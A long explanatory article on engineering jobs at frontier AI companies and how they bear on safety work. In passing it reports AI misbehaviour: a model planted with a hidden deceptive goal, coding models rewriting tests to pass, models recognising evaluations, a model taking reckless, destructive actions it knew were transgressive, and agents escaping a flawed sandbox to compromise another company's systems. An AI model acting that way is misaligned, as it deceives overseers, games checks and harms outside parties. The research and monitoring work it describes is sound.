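# Engineering jobs at frontier AI companies for people concerned about AI safety: the roles and their effect on safety work

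## How technical work and safety work are divided at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The heads of all three have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of human control. All three employ people to reduce that risk, but they employ many more to build and sell the models.

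This leaves some software engineers with a hard career decision. For example, a strong programmer with ten years in industry and no research publications, who worries about catastrophic risk from AI, might have an offer from one of these companies. The job might be on a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, or just as easily on the team that runs the computing clusters, whose work helps the safety researchers and everybody else. Accepting could put a capable, worried person close to the important decisions, or it could add another good engineer to the race that the person is worried about. The subject is currently contentious. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it.

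### How a company makes a model

The work begins with pretraining. Engineers train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next ones slightly better. A run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and much of the engineering is keeping those chips busy and recovering when some fail. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

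Safety work on model training includes choosing the data, since a company can leave out detailed material on subjects such as making pathogens. It also includes security, because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of the company's controls. Occasionally it affects whether a training run starts. Anthropic disclosed in the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

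Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid workers compare pairs of answers. Engineers train a second model on those preferences, then adjust the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Companies also train models in simulated environments, such as a software project with automatic tests, by rewarding success. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that Anthropic was recruiting for more than one team that builds such environments. The safety questions at this stage concern what the model should refuse, how honest it is, and what it does when a user is in trouble. For example, Andrea Vallone led research at OpenAI on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress,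 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

The next stage is testing. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help an amateur build a biological weapon or whether it deceives its operators when it appears to be unobserved. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a trained model, may look for signs of problems that its answers do not reveal. OpenAI has a "head of preparedness" for this work. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) described the post as covering safe development and deployment and preparation for the risks that the systems pose. In July 2026 the company was also looking for a specialist in biological and chemical risks, at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to *Help wanted* (Axios, 2026).

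At deployment, the company opens the model to customers and adds safeguards, which are systems that detect or block harmful use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions strict guardrails and "trusted access programs". Such programmes typically reserve a model's riskier abilities for customers the company has vetted.

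Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. Staff look for patterns of abuse, close accounts and pass what they learn to the teams preparing the next version. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That figure probably includes rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers. The stages overlap, and some monitoring has to begin inside the company because employees usually start using a new model long before the public does.

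### Job titles and purposes

A research scientist mainly chooses research questions and interprets results. A research engineer builds and runs the experiments, often without having a doctorate or publications. A software engineer builds and maintains systems that other people depend on, such as the product, internal tools or the computing cluster. The boundaries between these jobs are loose, and companies blur them further with catch-all titles such as "member of technical staff". Anthropic's engineers now have Claude write most of their code. A programmer without publications could plausibly get either engineering job.

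The main purpose of safety work is to reduce severe harm from AI. It includes alignment (getting models to do what people intend), interpretability, evaluations, safeguards and security. The main purpose of capabilities work is to make models more capable. You can't tell from a job's title whether it is a safety job, and labour statistics seldom separate the two kinds of work. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* defines an AI development job as one that needs specialised knowledge and directly contributes to the technical development of AI systems, which would include many jobs of both kinds.

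Technical work and safety work are hard to separate by purpose because the same code often serves both. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 plan by Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, to give a version of Claude a hidden goal. The model would use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to be an ordinary helpful assistant, and Hubinger wanted to know whether standard RLHF would remove the deception. The experiment was safety work, but it required a capable model, a cluster to train it on and working RLHF code, all of which the commercial product also needed. An engineer who made that RLHF code run twice as fast would have helped both Hubinger and the next release of Claude.

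Much testing software also serves both safety and capabilities work. Suppose an engineer writes a program that gives a model a thousand hacking problems and records how many it solves. A safety team can use the score to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release, and a capabilities team can use it to judge whether last week's training run improved the model.

Some code mainly serves either safety or commercial work. A filter that catches requests for nerve-agent recipes has little use outside safety, although a good one may let the company sell a model that it would otherwise have had to hold back. A camera driver for a consumer gadget has no bearing on catastrophic risk. Many engineering jobs involve shared tools and computing systems, which are harder to classify.

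### How many people do safety work

Frontier AI companies do not publish a count of their safety staff. The best-known outside estimate is in Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, after the companies declined to supply figures. Her column gives an estimate of 373 people working full time on safety across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

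Glass.ai reached the number by crawling LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who seemed to do safety-related work. This method can both undercount and overcount. It misses people who share little about their work online, as security staff have good reason to do. Glass.ai also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants, who are typically outsiders paid for each flaw they report and hardly count as full-time employees. It also counted people who try to keep chatbots from feeding users' psychosis, which is worthwhile work but mostly not closely related to catastrophic risk.

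OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but declined to offer better ones. Anthropic objected to its own figure of 119, saying that safety was "not siloed into one function". The objection has some force because much code serves both safety and other purposes, but outsiders can't check it unless the companies publish their own numbers. If Glass.ai missed two safety workers for every one it found, the true total would be around 1,100, still only about a tenth of the staff. The broad finding that safety workers are a small minority would therefore hold even if the estimates were far too low, though the precise percentage deserves little trust.

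Even a rough percentage can't be calculated for a single company. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had about 940 staff when 2024 ended and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. The count of 119 people dates from sometime between those two points, so they could make up anywhere from 2% to 13% of the company, depending on which headcount is used.

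The 11,000 include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the 3.4% understates the ratio of safety work to capabilities work. No public source gives that ratio.

To estimate how the work is divided, Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, and had a language model sort them by title into safety, capabilities and other. The safety share had been falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. Readers pointed out that the Anthropic sample left out posts that had appeared only on the company's separate alignment blog. More seriously, one commenter noted that the companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so the safety share of published work may not reflect what staff work on. Finke called the exercise an accurate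 measurement with a dubious connection to the thing of interest, which seems right.

### What job postings add

Denain and Hutcheson, writing for the research group Epoch AI, categorized the jobs that frontier AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs, which they call go-to-market roles, had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
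|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Part of that: technical help for customers adopting AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The jobs in the third row are for technically able people who fit AI into a client's business, so they matter more to programmers than they may seem to. At OpenAI they outnumbered research openings by more than two to one. OpenAI had 21 vacancies in chip development, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its listed roles. That implies roughly 700 vacancies in all and perhaps 50 in research, only some of them in safety research. Denain and Hutcheson give no matching breakdown for Google DeepMind, where Google's existing sales organisation handles the selling.

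*Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI's overview page, describes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, last updated on 25 November 2026, but lists no newer split between research and sales. The March shares are nine months old and come from a period when Anthropic was growing very fast.

Vacancies are also a poor guide to who already works somewhere. Denain and Hutcheson caution that a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Counts of vacancies also overrepresent jobs whose advertisements stay up longer. Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for this field, tracked 500 roles and found that post-training jobs stayed open for a median of 19 days, compared with 52 for jobs in safeguards and adversarial testing. If companies opened both kinds at the same rate, a snapshot would show nearly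 three safeguards and adversarial testing jobs for each post-training job, making safety hiring look stronger than it was. Hannay's figures come from a short draft and cover 94 companies, most of them not at the frontier, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

Headcounts and vacancies don't show how companies divide their computing power, or compute, which may matter more than staff numbers for AI research. Without compute, even a safety team with ten good engineers will run few experiments. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026. That is almost $1.9 million for each employee, though some of it went on serving customers. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a new safety team in 2023, but Olson recalls that the team was gone within a year. Headcounts can also understate how much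 a few people contribute. One person was the main author of the long "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave, and about a dozen people at DeepMind did most of the protein-folding work that led to a Nobel Prize.

### Three views of the offer

The difference one more engineer would make matters more to the programmer than the size of the safety teams. The counterfactual impact of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. If the company would have hired someone nearly as good, most of the job's output would have existed anyway. The impact then depends on the gap between the two engineers' work and on what each would have done elsewhere.

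People who share the programmer's worries give three answers. Some hold that any strong engineering job at a careful company is worth taking, even one on general tools or infrastructure, because it strengthens a developer that takes the risks seriously and speeds up its safety research along with everything else. Others would accept only a job meant mainly to reduce risk, since general engineering also speeds up the capabilities work that creates the danger. A third group would turn the offer down and work elsewhere, for instance at an independent testing organisation, a university or a government institute. The essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* takes this third position. It criticises the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for listing posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety jobs when some looked like "engineering support roles", and for not warning applicants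 about how the companies had behaved.

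## Engineering jobs on safety and security teams

Frontier AI companies offer five main kinds of engineering job meant to reduce risk: interpretability engineering, alignment research engineering, evaluations and red teaming, safeguards, and security of model weights. Several of these jobs require no research experience. Job advertisements give the most detailed public account of the work, but they are recruiting material, so they are better evidence of what an engineer would build than of how much it would matter. Companies also rewrite them often, and many are undated.

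### Interpretability engineering

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations and passes them through many layers before it produces a word. Interpretability researchers study these activations. The software that serves a model to customers discards activations almost as soon as it computes them, so researchers need a version that can copy them out while the model runs. It must also be able to change activations partway through and let the model continue, which engineers call steering.

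Building that version is a large part of Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* role. The engineer also runs large training jobs for the tools that analyse activations, and writes software that lets researchers start experiments without hitting engineering problems. The users are interpretability researchers and, more recently, the people who audit models before release. Without this work, researchers could still study toy models on a single machine, but not the models the public uses. Anthropic calls engineering and infrastructure a bottleneck for the team. Saying so helps it recruit, but the company had already explained why at some length in 2024.

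Anthropic no longer requires research experience for its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* job, though an older copy of the posting listed some experience contributing to empirical AI research as a requirement. The company may have dropped this because more of the work is now infrastructure. Its *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* job focuses even more on infrastructure and also requires no research experience. The work includes storing petabytes of research data, scheduling chips, and turning research code into dependable audit software.

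Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) combines interpretability with alignment. The team's uses of interpretability include model forensics, which means working out why a model behaved as it did. Applicants need three years in software or machine learning and experience working with research teams, both of which a programmer could have gained without publishing anything.

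### From a running model to a safety audit

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how a team of 18 scaled up dictionary learning, a method for finding features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts. The team first tried the method on a small model in 2023. By May 2024 they had found tens of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model.

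Engineers start by adding code to the model that copies the activations at a chosen layer. They then run the model over a huge collection of text and save one record for each token, or fragment of a word. For the 2023 study, they had 100 billion records of about a kilobyte each, or about 100 terabytes.

They then had to shuffle the records. Neighbouring records come from the same document, and a network trained on them in sequence can learn patterns that merely reflect the order. At first the team split the shuffle into many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out its own share. This was quick to program but scaled badly. If each job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, shuffling 100 terabytes takes 1,000 jobs, which together read 100 petabytes. The shuffles took hours and later days.

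The replacement works like dealing cards into piles. Each job reads only its own slice of the data, shuffles it and deals it into, for example, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs form one pile, the second files form another, and so on, so each pile holds a random hundredth of the dataset. The engineers repeat the process on each pile until it fits in one machine's memory. In this example, 100 terabytes becomes piles of one terabyte, then piles of 10 gigabytes, which one machine can finish shuffling. The jobs read the data three times in total, or 300 terabytes instead of 100 petabytes. The team took the idea from a blog post and extended it. Anthropic admits that better methods exist, but this one removed the bottleneck, so the engineers moved on to other work.

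Engineers use the shuffled records to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list. It then uses those features to approximate the original activation. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and the use of too many features at once. In its newer advertisement, Anthropic compares this step to pretraining a language model, since it can involve thousands of chips.

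At this point the researchers have millions of features and don't know what any of them means. To find out, they look at the text that activates each one most strongly. The team used 100 million tokens for this, which made at least 100 trillion token-feature pairs to consider. Each job took a slice of the text and a slice of the features. For each feature, it kept only the tokens with the highest activations and a larger random sample of the other tokens that activated it. Another pass merged the results. Researchers also needed to see how each feature responded to the surrounding words, but those activations were scattered across the dataset. The engineers added a pass that copied them into separate files for each group of features, so that later jobs could read only what they needed. The result is a web page for each feature with examples of the text that activates it.

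The same kind of tool now contributes to decisions about new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the 2026 report on that model's abilities and risks, includes a long alignment assessment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the assessment's methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Investigators then calculated how strongly each feature influenced the model's behavior. Some features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

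A feature can be active during an incident without having caused it. Investigators can test whether it did by turning the feature up or down and running the model again, which is why Anthropic lists a system for steering models at scale among its interpretability engineers' projects. If a release is a week away and shuffling the data takes three days, the team will have time to examine fewer incidents.

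In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Interpretability work indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding is useful because a model that doesn't recognise a boundary probably needs different training from one that recognises it and crosses it anyway.

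The engineering has also changed since 2024. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a way to turn activations directly into English. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Engineers on such a project train and run two additional language models, so the job is more like post-training than data processing. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to investigate why the model sometimes replied in an unexpected language, and traced the problem to malformed training data.

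The method also picked up signs that Claude recognised it was being tested. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports these signs on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. It also notes that the method's descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined. Auditors therefore need to confirm a finding another way before relying on it, so engineers have more tools to build.

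### Alignment research engineering

Alignment research engineers build experiments that test how models behave and how to change that behaviour. One sample project in Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train a model to subvert the company's safety techniques and measure how often it succeeds. Hubinger's plan for a Claude with a hidden goal was similar work. In another project, several models debate during reinforcement learning. The hope is that a person can judge a question too hard to settle alone by listening to two capable models argue about it.

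Engineers on safety teams write the training environments, the scripts that generate test questions and the tools that score the results. Alignment researchers use all of these, as do the staff who assess each new model before release. Without such engineers, many of the field's proposals would go untested. For example, someone has to build a deceptive model before anyone can tell whether a method catches deceptive models.

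OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* job is on a team that works on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The work starts with real failures. For example, if an agent deleted files that it should have left alone, the team would turn the incident into training data, so that later models behave better, and into a test that shows whether they do.

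Another OpenAI team studies chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A monitor, often a second model, can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, the company uses such monitors on its largest reinforcement learning runs. The job includes measuring when monitors are reliable and finding which kinds of training make the reasoning harder to read.

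Companies are automating some of this work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes A3, an agent that automates the fine-tuning used to correct safety problems. Engineers in these jobs are therefore likely to spend more time building systems that run experiments and less time running experiments themselves.

A programmer from another industry would find these jobs fairly hard to get. Anthropic asks for some experience contributing to empirical AI research, but not for formal credentials. This comes from a copy of the advertisement that still refers to Claude 4, a 2025 model, so the requirement may have changed. OpenAI's monitorability team wants people who have trained, evaluated or debugged large models. Its agent safety team is more open. It accepts people from research engineering, machine-learning engineering or quantitative research, and says they need no background in safety.

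### Evaluations and red teaming

Evaluation engineers typically build software that gives a model a task and some tools, records everything the model does and scores thousands of attempts. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The team measures risk before and after adding protections, which gives some idea of how much they reduce it.

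Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) describes an engineer who tests the company's products as a malicious customer might and automates the tests so that they can run continuously. Product and policy teams use the findings to decide what to fix.

Executives use evaluations to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Without evaluations, a company couldn't tell whether a model had reached the danger levels set out in its safety policy. Some results may also be meant for governments. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* works on a small technical team within the company's policy organisation. In 2026 the team is concentrating on highly autonomous and self-improving systems.

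Much of the difficulty is in making a test look real. If a model behaves well because it has recognised an evaluation, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Anthropic's alignment researchers measure how easily transcripts from Petri, their automated auditing tool, can be told apart from transcripts of real use. They have also tried giving the auditing model real resources from deployment to see whether that makes its tests more convincing. A lot of this is ordinary software work, such as giving a simulated office files with plausible histories and tools that fail in plausible ways.

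Google DeepMind and Anthropic both require relevant experience. Google DeepMind requires five years of experience in deep learning or with large models, but treats a PhD and publications as a bonus. Anthropic's red team job requires no research background, but it does require experience in security testing and with attacks on AI models, plus public work such as published vulnerability reports. A security engineer could plausibly qualify after some months of testing AI systems and publishing the results.

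### Safeguards

Many safeguards are classifiers, programs that sort conversations or accounts by how likely they are to be harmful. In a recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards team described classifiers and probes that run on every turn of a conversation with Claude Opus. The hard cases are requests that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about a software flaw may come from the person responsible for fixing it.

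These checks also have to be fast and reliable. If one fails, the company must either turn customers away or serve them without the check. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, API Safety* makes the engineer responsible for the speed and availability of safeguards across a very large volume of requests. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) includes monitoring across many sessions, since a coordinated campaign may look harmless in any single conversation. It also includes systems for acting against accounts that repeatedly break the rules.

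Other engineers build the internal tools behind the safeguards. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* role involves building web applications that colleagues use to label data, review cases where the model failed and look for patterns. These tools help policy staff and researchers find and fix problems sooner. Without safeguards engineers, a company would have to withhold a model's riskier abilities from everyone or release them with little protection.

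This is probably the easiest kind of safety work for an ordinary programmer to enter. OpenAI's safety tools job requires experience with web technologies, databases and a language such as Python, but the company says applicants don't need direct experience with AI. Google DeepMind wants people who have worked in a "frontier AI environment", which excludes most applicants. Engineers on the team for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* job choose their own projects, test prototypes on past data and a portion of live traffic, and then either hand them to a production team or abandon them. Anthropic wants people who have led research projects independently, and plans for the team to have about three researchers for every software engineer.

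Readers of the Anthropic recruitment post disagreed about how much safeguards matter. One commenter argued that preventing misuse of Claude reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than alignment work does, because criminals could use stolen or freely downloadable models, and most misuse of commercial services would involve other companies' models. The head of the team replied that good safeguards put pressure on competitors to match them, and cited having been influenced by Anthropic's decisions while working at Google DeepMind. Another commenter thought the best argument for safeguards work was that the same methods might help to control misaligned models. That seems plausible for software that monitors agents, which has to spot a harmful plan whether a user or the model came up with it, but it is much less convincing for a filter on questions about pathogens.

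### Security of model weights

Security engineers try to stop anyone from stealing or tampering with a model. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* role covers the whole path to the weights, from the hardware in data centres to the software that controls access. Sample projects include encrypting checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), giving each machine a verifiable identity, and isolating networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest. The engineer has to plan for dishonest employees as well as outside attackers.

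Everyone at the company depends on this work, including other safety teams. Interpretability researchers need unusually deep access to the newest models, and each new way to access the weights could also be used to steal them. Anthropic's infrastructure job for interpretability therefore includes building a hardened environment where researchers can experiment directly on frontier weights. Without one, the company would have to restrict the research or accept a greater risk of theft.

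OpenAI asks for experience in securing cloud systems and data centres, but not for research experience or any background in machine learning. For somebody who already works in security, this may be the most direct route into a frontier AI company. Google's own security staff probably do some of the equivalent work for Google DeepMind.

The value of security work also depends less on trusting the employer than that of the other four kinds of work. A good evaluation achieves little if executives ignore the result, and a company can switch off a safeguard that reduces sales too much. Stolen weights are dangerous however the company behaves, and the owner can't take them back from a criminal group or hostile government. An engineer who thinks OpenAI is reckless can therefore still want to keep its models from being stolen, and can take a security job there without contradiction.

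The argument has limits. The commenter who doubted the value of safeguards expected powerful models to be stolen by default, and estimated that freely downloadable models were 6 to 12 months behind the best. If both claims are right, preventing a theft keeps a dangerous ability from the thief for perhaps a year. The delay could still be very valuable if companies use it to prepare defences.

Better security can also help a company move faster. With stronger protections, Anthropic might not have had to delay its training run. That is a drawback of the job for anyone who thinks such delays are valuable. Security also protects a company's commercial lead, and it is less reassuring to someone who mainly fears what the company's own leaders might do with the model. Not all security jobs involve protecting weights, either. OpenAI's security team supports all of the company's products and research,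 so a new employee might spend much of their time on ordinary corporate systems. Still, for someone who distrusts the employer, protecting weights is easier to justify than any of the other jobs described here.

### Where job titles mislead

The word "research" in a job title doesn't reliably show whether the job requires research experience. Some research engineers need none, while others set a research agenda, which is closer to what a research scientist does.

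| Company and title | Research background | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Research Engineer, Interpretability | None required | $315,000–560,000 |
| Anthropic: Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science | Some empirical AI research | $315,000–340,000 |
| Anthropic: Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs | Record of independent projects | $350,000–850,000 |
| Google DeepMind: Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment | Experience working with research teams | $174,000–253,000 |
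| Google DeepMind: Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment | Experience running AI experiments | $174,000–253,000 |
| OpenAI: Researcher, Agent Safety | Research or machine-learning engineering, or similar | $380,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI: Software Engineer, Safety Engineering | None required | $185,000–385,000 |
| OpenAI: Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security | None required | $266,000–445,000 |

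The salaries exclude shares, which can be worth a great deal, and Google's exclude a target bonus of 15%.

Titles can also give the wrong impression of what a job is for. Anthropic's *Research Engineer* vacancy on its Cybersecurity RL team sounds like a security job, but the engineer would train Claude to be better at writing secure code and repairing vulnerabilities, which is capabilities work, although it may help defenders. The team belongs to Horizons, the group that leads Anthropic's reinforcement learning and has contributed to every release of Claude. Much of OpenAI's API Safety job, by contrast, is building safeguards, but applicants looking for safety work might overlook it because it belongs to the product organisation.

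An engineer's tools can improve the product even on a safety team. OpenAI uses the problems found by its chain-of-thought monitors to improve its reward functions and training environments. That should make the models safer, and it probably makes them more useful too, since a model that cheats on its training tasks is also a worse programmer. OpenAI also expects its safety tools engineers to turn successful internal tools into products for outside developers. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* role involves infrastructure that serves research publications, policy campaigns, safety systems and products. The older interpretability advertisement mentions a joint project with the pretraining team.

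Safety jobs can also address harms that have little to do with catastrophe. OpenAI's safety tools job focuses on mental health and protecting vulnerable users, and Anthropic's red team job includes payment fraud. An engineer who joined to prevent a catastrophe might be disappointed. Applicants can ask which teams used the last few things the group built, and what they used them for.

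## Research tools and infrastructure jobs

Many engineers at frontier AI companies build systems that safety and capabilities researchers both use, such as the software that launches experiments and the clusters that run them. Much of this work is research acceleration, which means building tools and systems that speed up other people's research. In a typical example, Anthropic's *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* builds applications for teams working on both AI safety and capabilities, and doesn't need experience in machine learning or research. As with the RLHF code in Hubinger's experiment, the benefit depends on who uses the system, which the engineer usually doesn't decide.

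### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose an alignment researcher notices that a coding model sometimes cheats in training by rewriting an automatic test so that it passes, rather than fixing the broken program. The researcher wants a second model to read each attempt and penalise cheating, to see whether the coding model stops cheating or just hides it better. This is a safety experiment, but a capabilities researcher testing a new kind of reward would follow nearly the same steps.

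The researcher starts by writing code, which mostly means copying an existing training program and changing the part that calculates the reward. The change might take fifty lines if that part is a separate component, but if it is mixed in with the rest of the program, the researcher could lose a week and break a colleague's experiment. Google DeepMind has a team that maintains the code for training Gemini, its main family of models. According to DeepMind's job listing *Software Engineer, Gemini Pretraining Codebase*, the team keeps the code reliable and correct, fixes breakages, and tries to make new ideas as easy as possible to test.

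Automatic tests check new code before it joins the shared codebase. If they take 40 minutes, a researcher gets perhaps ten tries a day. Cutting that to four minutes lets the researcher fix each mistake while still remembering what caused it. Developer productivity engineers work on delays like this. In OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Productivity* role, they speed up the work of the engineers who maintain the company's training software, partly by making their tests faster. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Accelerator Build Infrastructure* role is closer to the hardware and involves compilers and the other tools that turn source code into programs for specialised chips. Anthropic suggests that people who have worked on game engines or embedded systems would suit it.

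Next, the researcher asks for 64 chips for two days to run the experiment. A program called a scheduler decides when and where the job runs, and it has to find 64 free chips with fast enough connections between them. Engineers can shorten the wait by fitting small jobs into gaps, or by lending one team's idle chips to another. They can also build a way to pause a job for something more urgent and resume it later. Other engineers build the clusters themselves. Anthropic's *Senior Software Engineer, Infrastructure* job listing gives their size as thousands to hundreds of thousands of machines. According to Contrary Research, which publishes reports for investors, OpenAI's engineers had to fix faults in storage, networking and scheduling that appeared only when the systems grew large.

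When the job launches, it needs reinforcement learning infrastructure because the model has to produce its own training data, unlike in pretraining, where the data already exists. Many copies of the model attempt coding tasks, and after each round of training they need the new weights before they continue. If most attempts take one minute and a few take ten, hundreds of chips may sit idle while the slow attempts finish. Engineers can let the other copies start new tasks in the meantime, but the model then learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. OpenAI has worked on this kind of problem for years. Its early system, Rapid, coordinated hundreds of graphics chips and tens of thousands of processor cores for OpenAI Five, a model that learned by playing against itself.

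Companies run the model's code in sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a program can fail or misbehave without affecting anything outside. Anthropic's *Infrastructure Engineer, Sandboxing* role includes running these environments at large scale and working with security staff on their isolation. Start-up time matters a lot. If the experiment makes 100,000 attempts and each one needs a sandbox that takes 30 seconds to start, the start-ups alone use more than 800 hours of machine time.

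A sandbox also has to be secure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI总裁* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later admitted that the sandboxing had been flawed and that the AI had found a creative way out. According to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), OpenAI then slowed several runs and reworked many of its processes, which Brockman called very painful. Of all the shared systems, sandboxes probably have the most direct value for safety, since they contain a model whatever the purpose of the experiment, but they also let a company train more capable agents.

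When a job crashes three hours in, the cause could be new reward code, a faulty chip, a full disk or a change somebody else made that morning. Engineers can prevent some crashes by making every job run a tiny version of itself first. They can also write error messages that identify the cause, so the researcher doesn't have to search the logs of 64 chips. OpenAI wants productivity engineers who see a colleague run into a problem and immediately wonder how to stop it happening again.

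The researcher fixes the bug and reruns the job from its last checkpoint. If the system saves one every hour, a crash wastes about half an hour of work on average, or 32 chip-hours. If it saves one a day, the average loss is 768 chip-hours. Saving too often slows training, so engineers also try to make each save faster.

When the run finishes, a chart shows that the penalties for cheating have fallen. The model may be cheating less, or it may have learned to fool the second model, so the researcher has to read a few hundred attempts to find out. A viewer that sorts them by the second model's verdict and highlights every change to a test file might cut the reading from two days to an afternoon. Anthropic lists similar projects for its research tools engineers, including visualisations that help researchers find the ways a model fails. Safety researchers probably gain more from help with this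 step than capabilities researchers do, since a capabilities researcher can often get most of the answer from a benchmark score.

Finally, the researcher shares the result. In 2024, DeepMind was hiring for a platform team whose work included systems to log, store, search and analyse large quantities of experiment data. A colleague can use such a system to find the run, see the exact code and settings, and repeat it. Searching past runs can also keep someone from spending a week retesting an idea that has already failed.

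An engineer can make one of these steps much faster without getting the result much sooner. If the researcher waits two days for chips, cutting the tests from 40 minutes to four makes little difference. A good infrastructure engineer therefore spends a lot of time finding out what slows researchers down.

### Anthropic's Research Productivity organisation

Anthropic has an organisation for this work, called Research Productivity. It builds infrastructure and systems to speed up research across the company, including tools meant to make the research process faster over time, according to the 10 September listing *Software Engineer, Research Infrastructure* (2026).

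The engineer works directly with researchers, learns how they work and tries to anticipate how their needs will change. The engineer also leads projects that last several months and begin without a clear specification. For example, several teams might complain that their experiments start slowly. The engineer might find that each experiment makes its own copy of the same data, design a shared store, persuade the teams to switch to it, and keep it working as ten times as many experiments come to rely on it. The engineer also makes architectural decisions that other teams build on, helps set technical standards and mentors colleagues.

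The job does not require a research record. Anthropic asks for experience designing, building and running large distributed systems, which are programs spread over many machines. Applicants should also have led ambiguous projects, made architectural decisions and brought several teams to agreement. Experience with machine learning infrastructure is a bonus. The education requirement is a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

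The programmer with ten years in industry and no publications could therefore apply, but this is a senior job. An excellent programmer who has never led a large project probably wouldn't get it. The salary is $405,000 to $625,000, well above the range in Anthropic's alignment research listing. That listing is older, so the current gap may be smaller, but Anthropic clearly doesn't treat research infrastructure as junior support work.

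### Equivalents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

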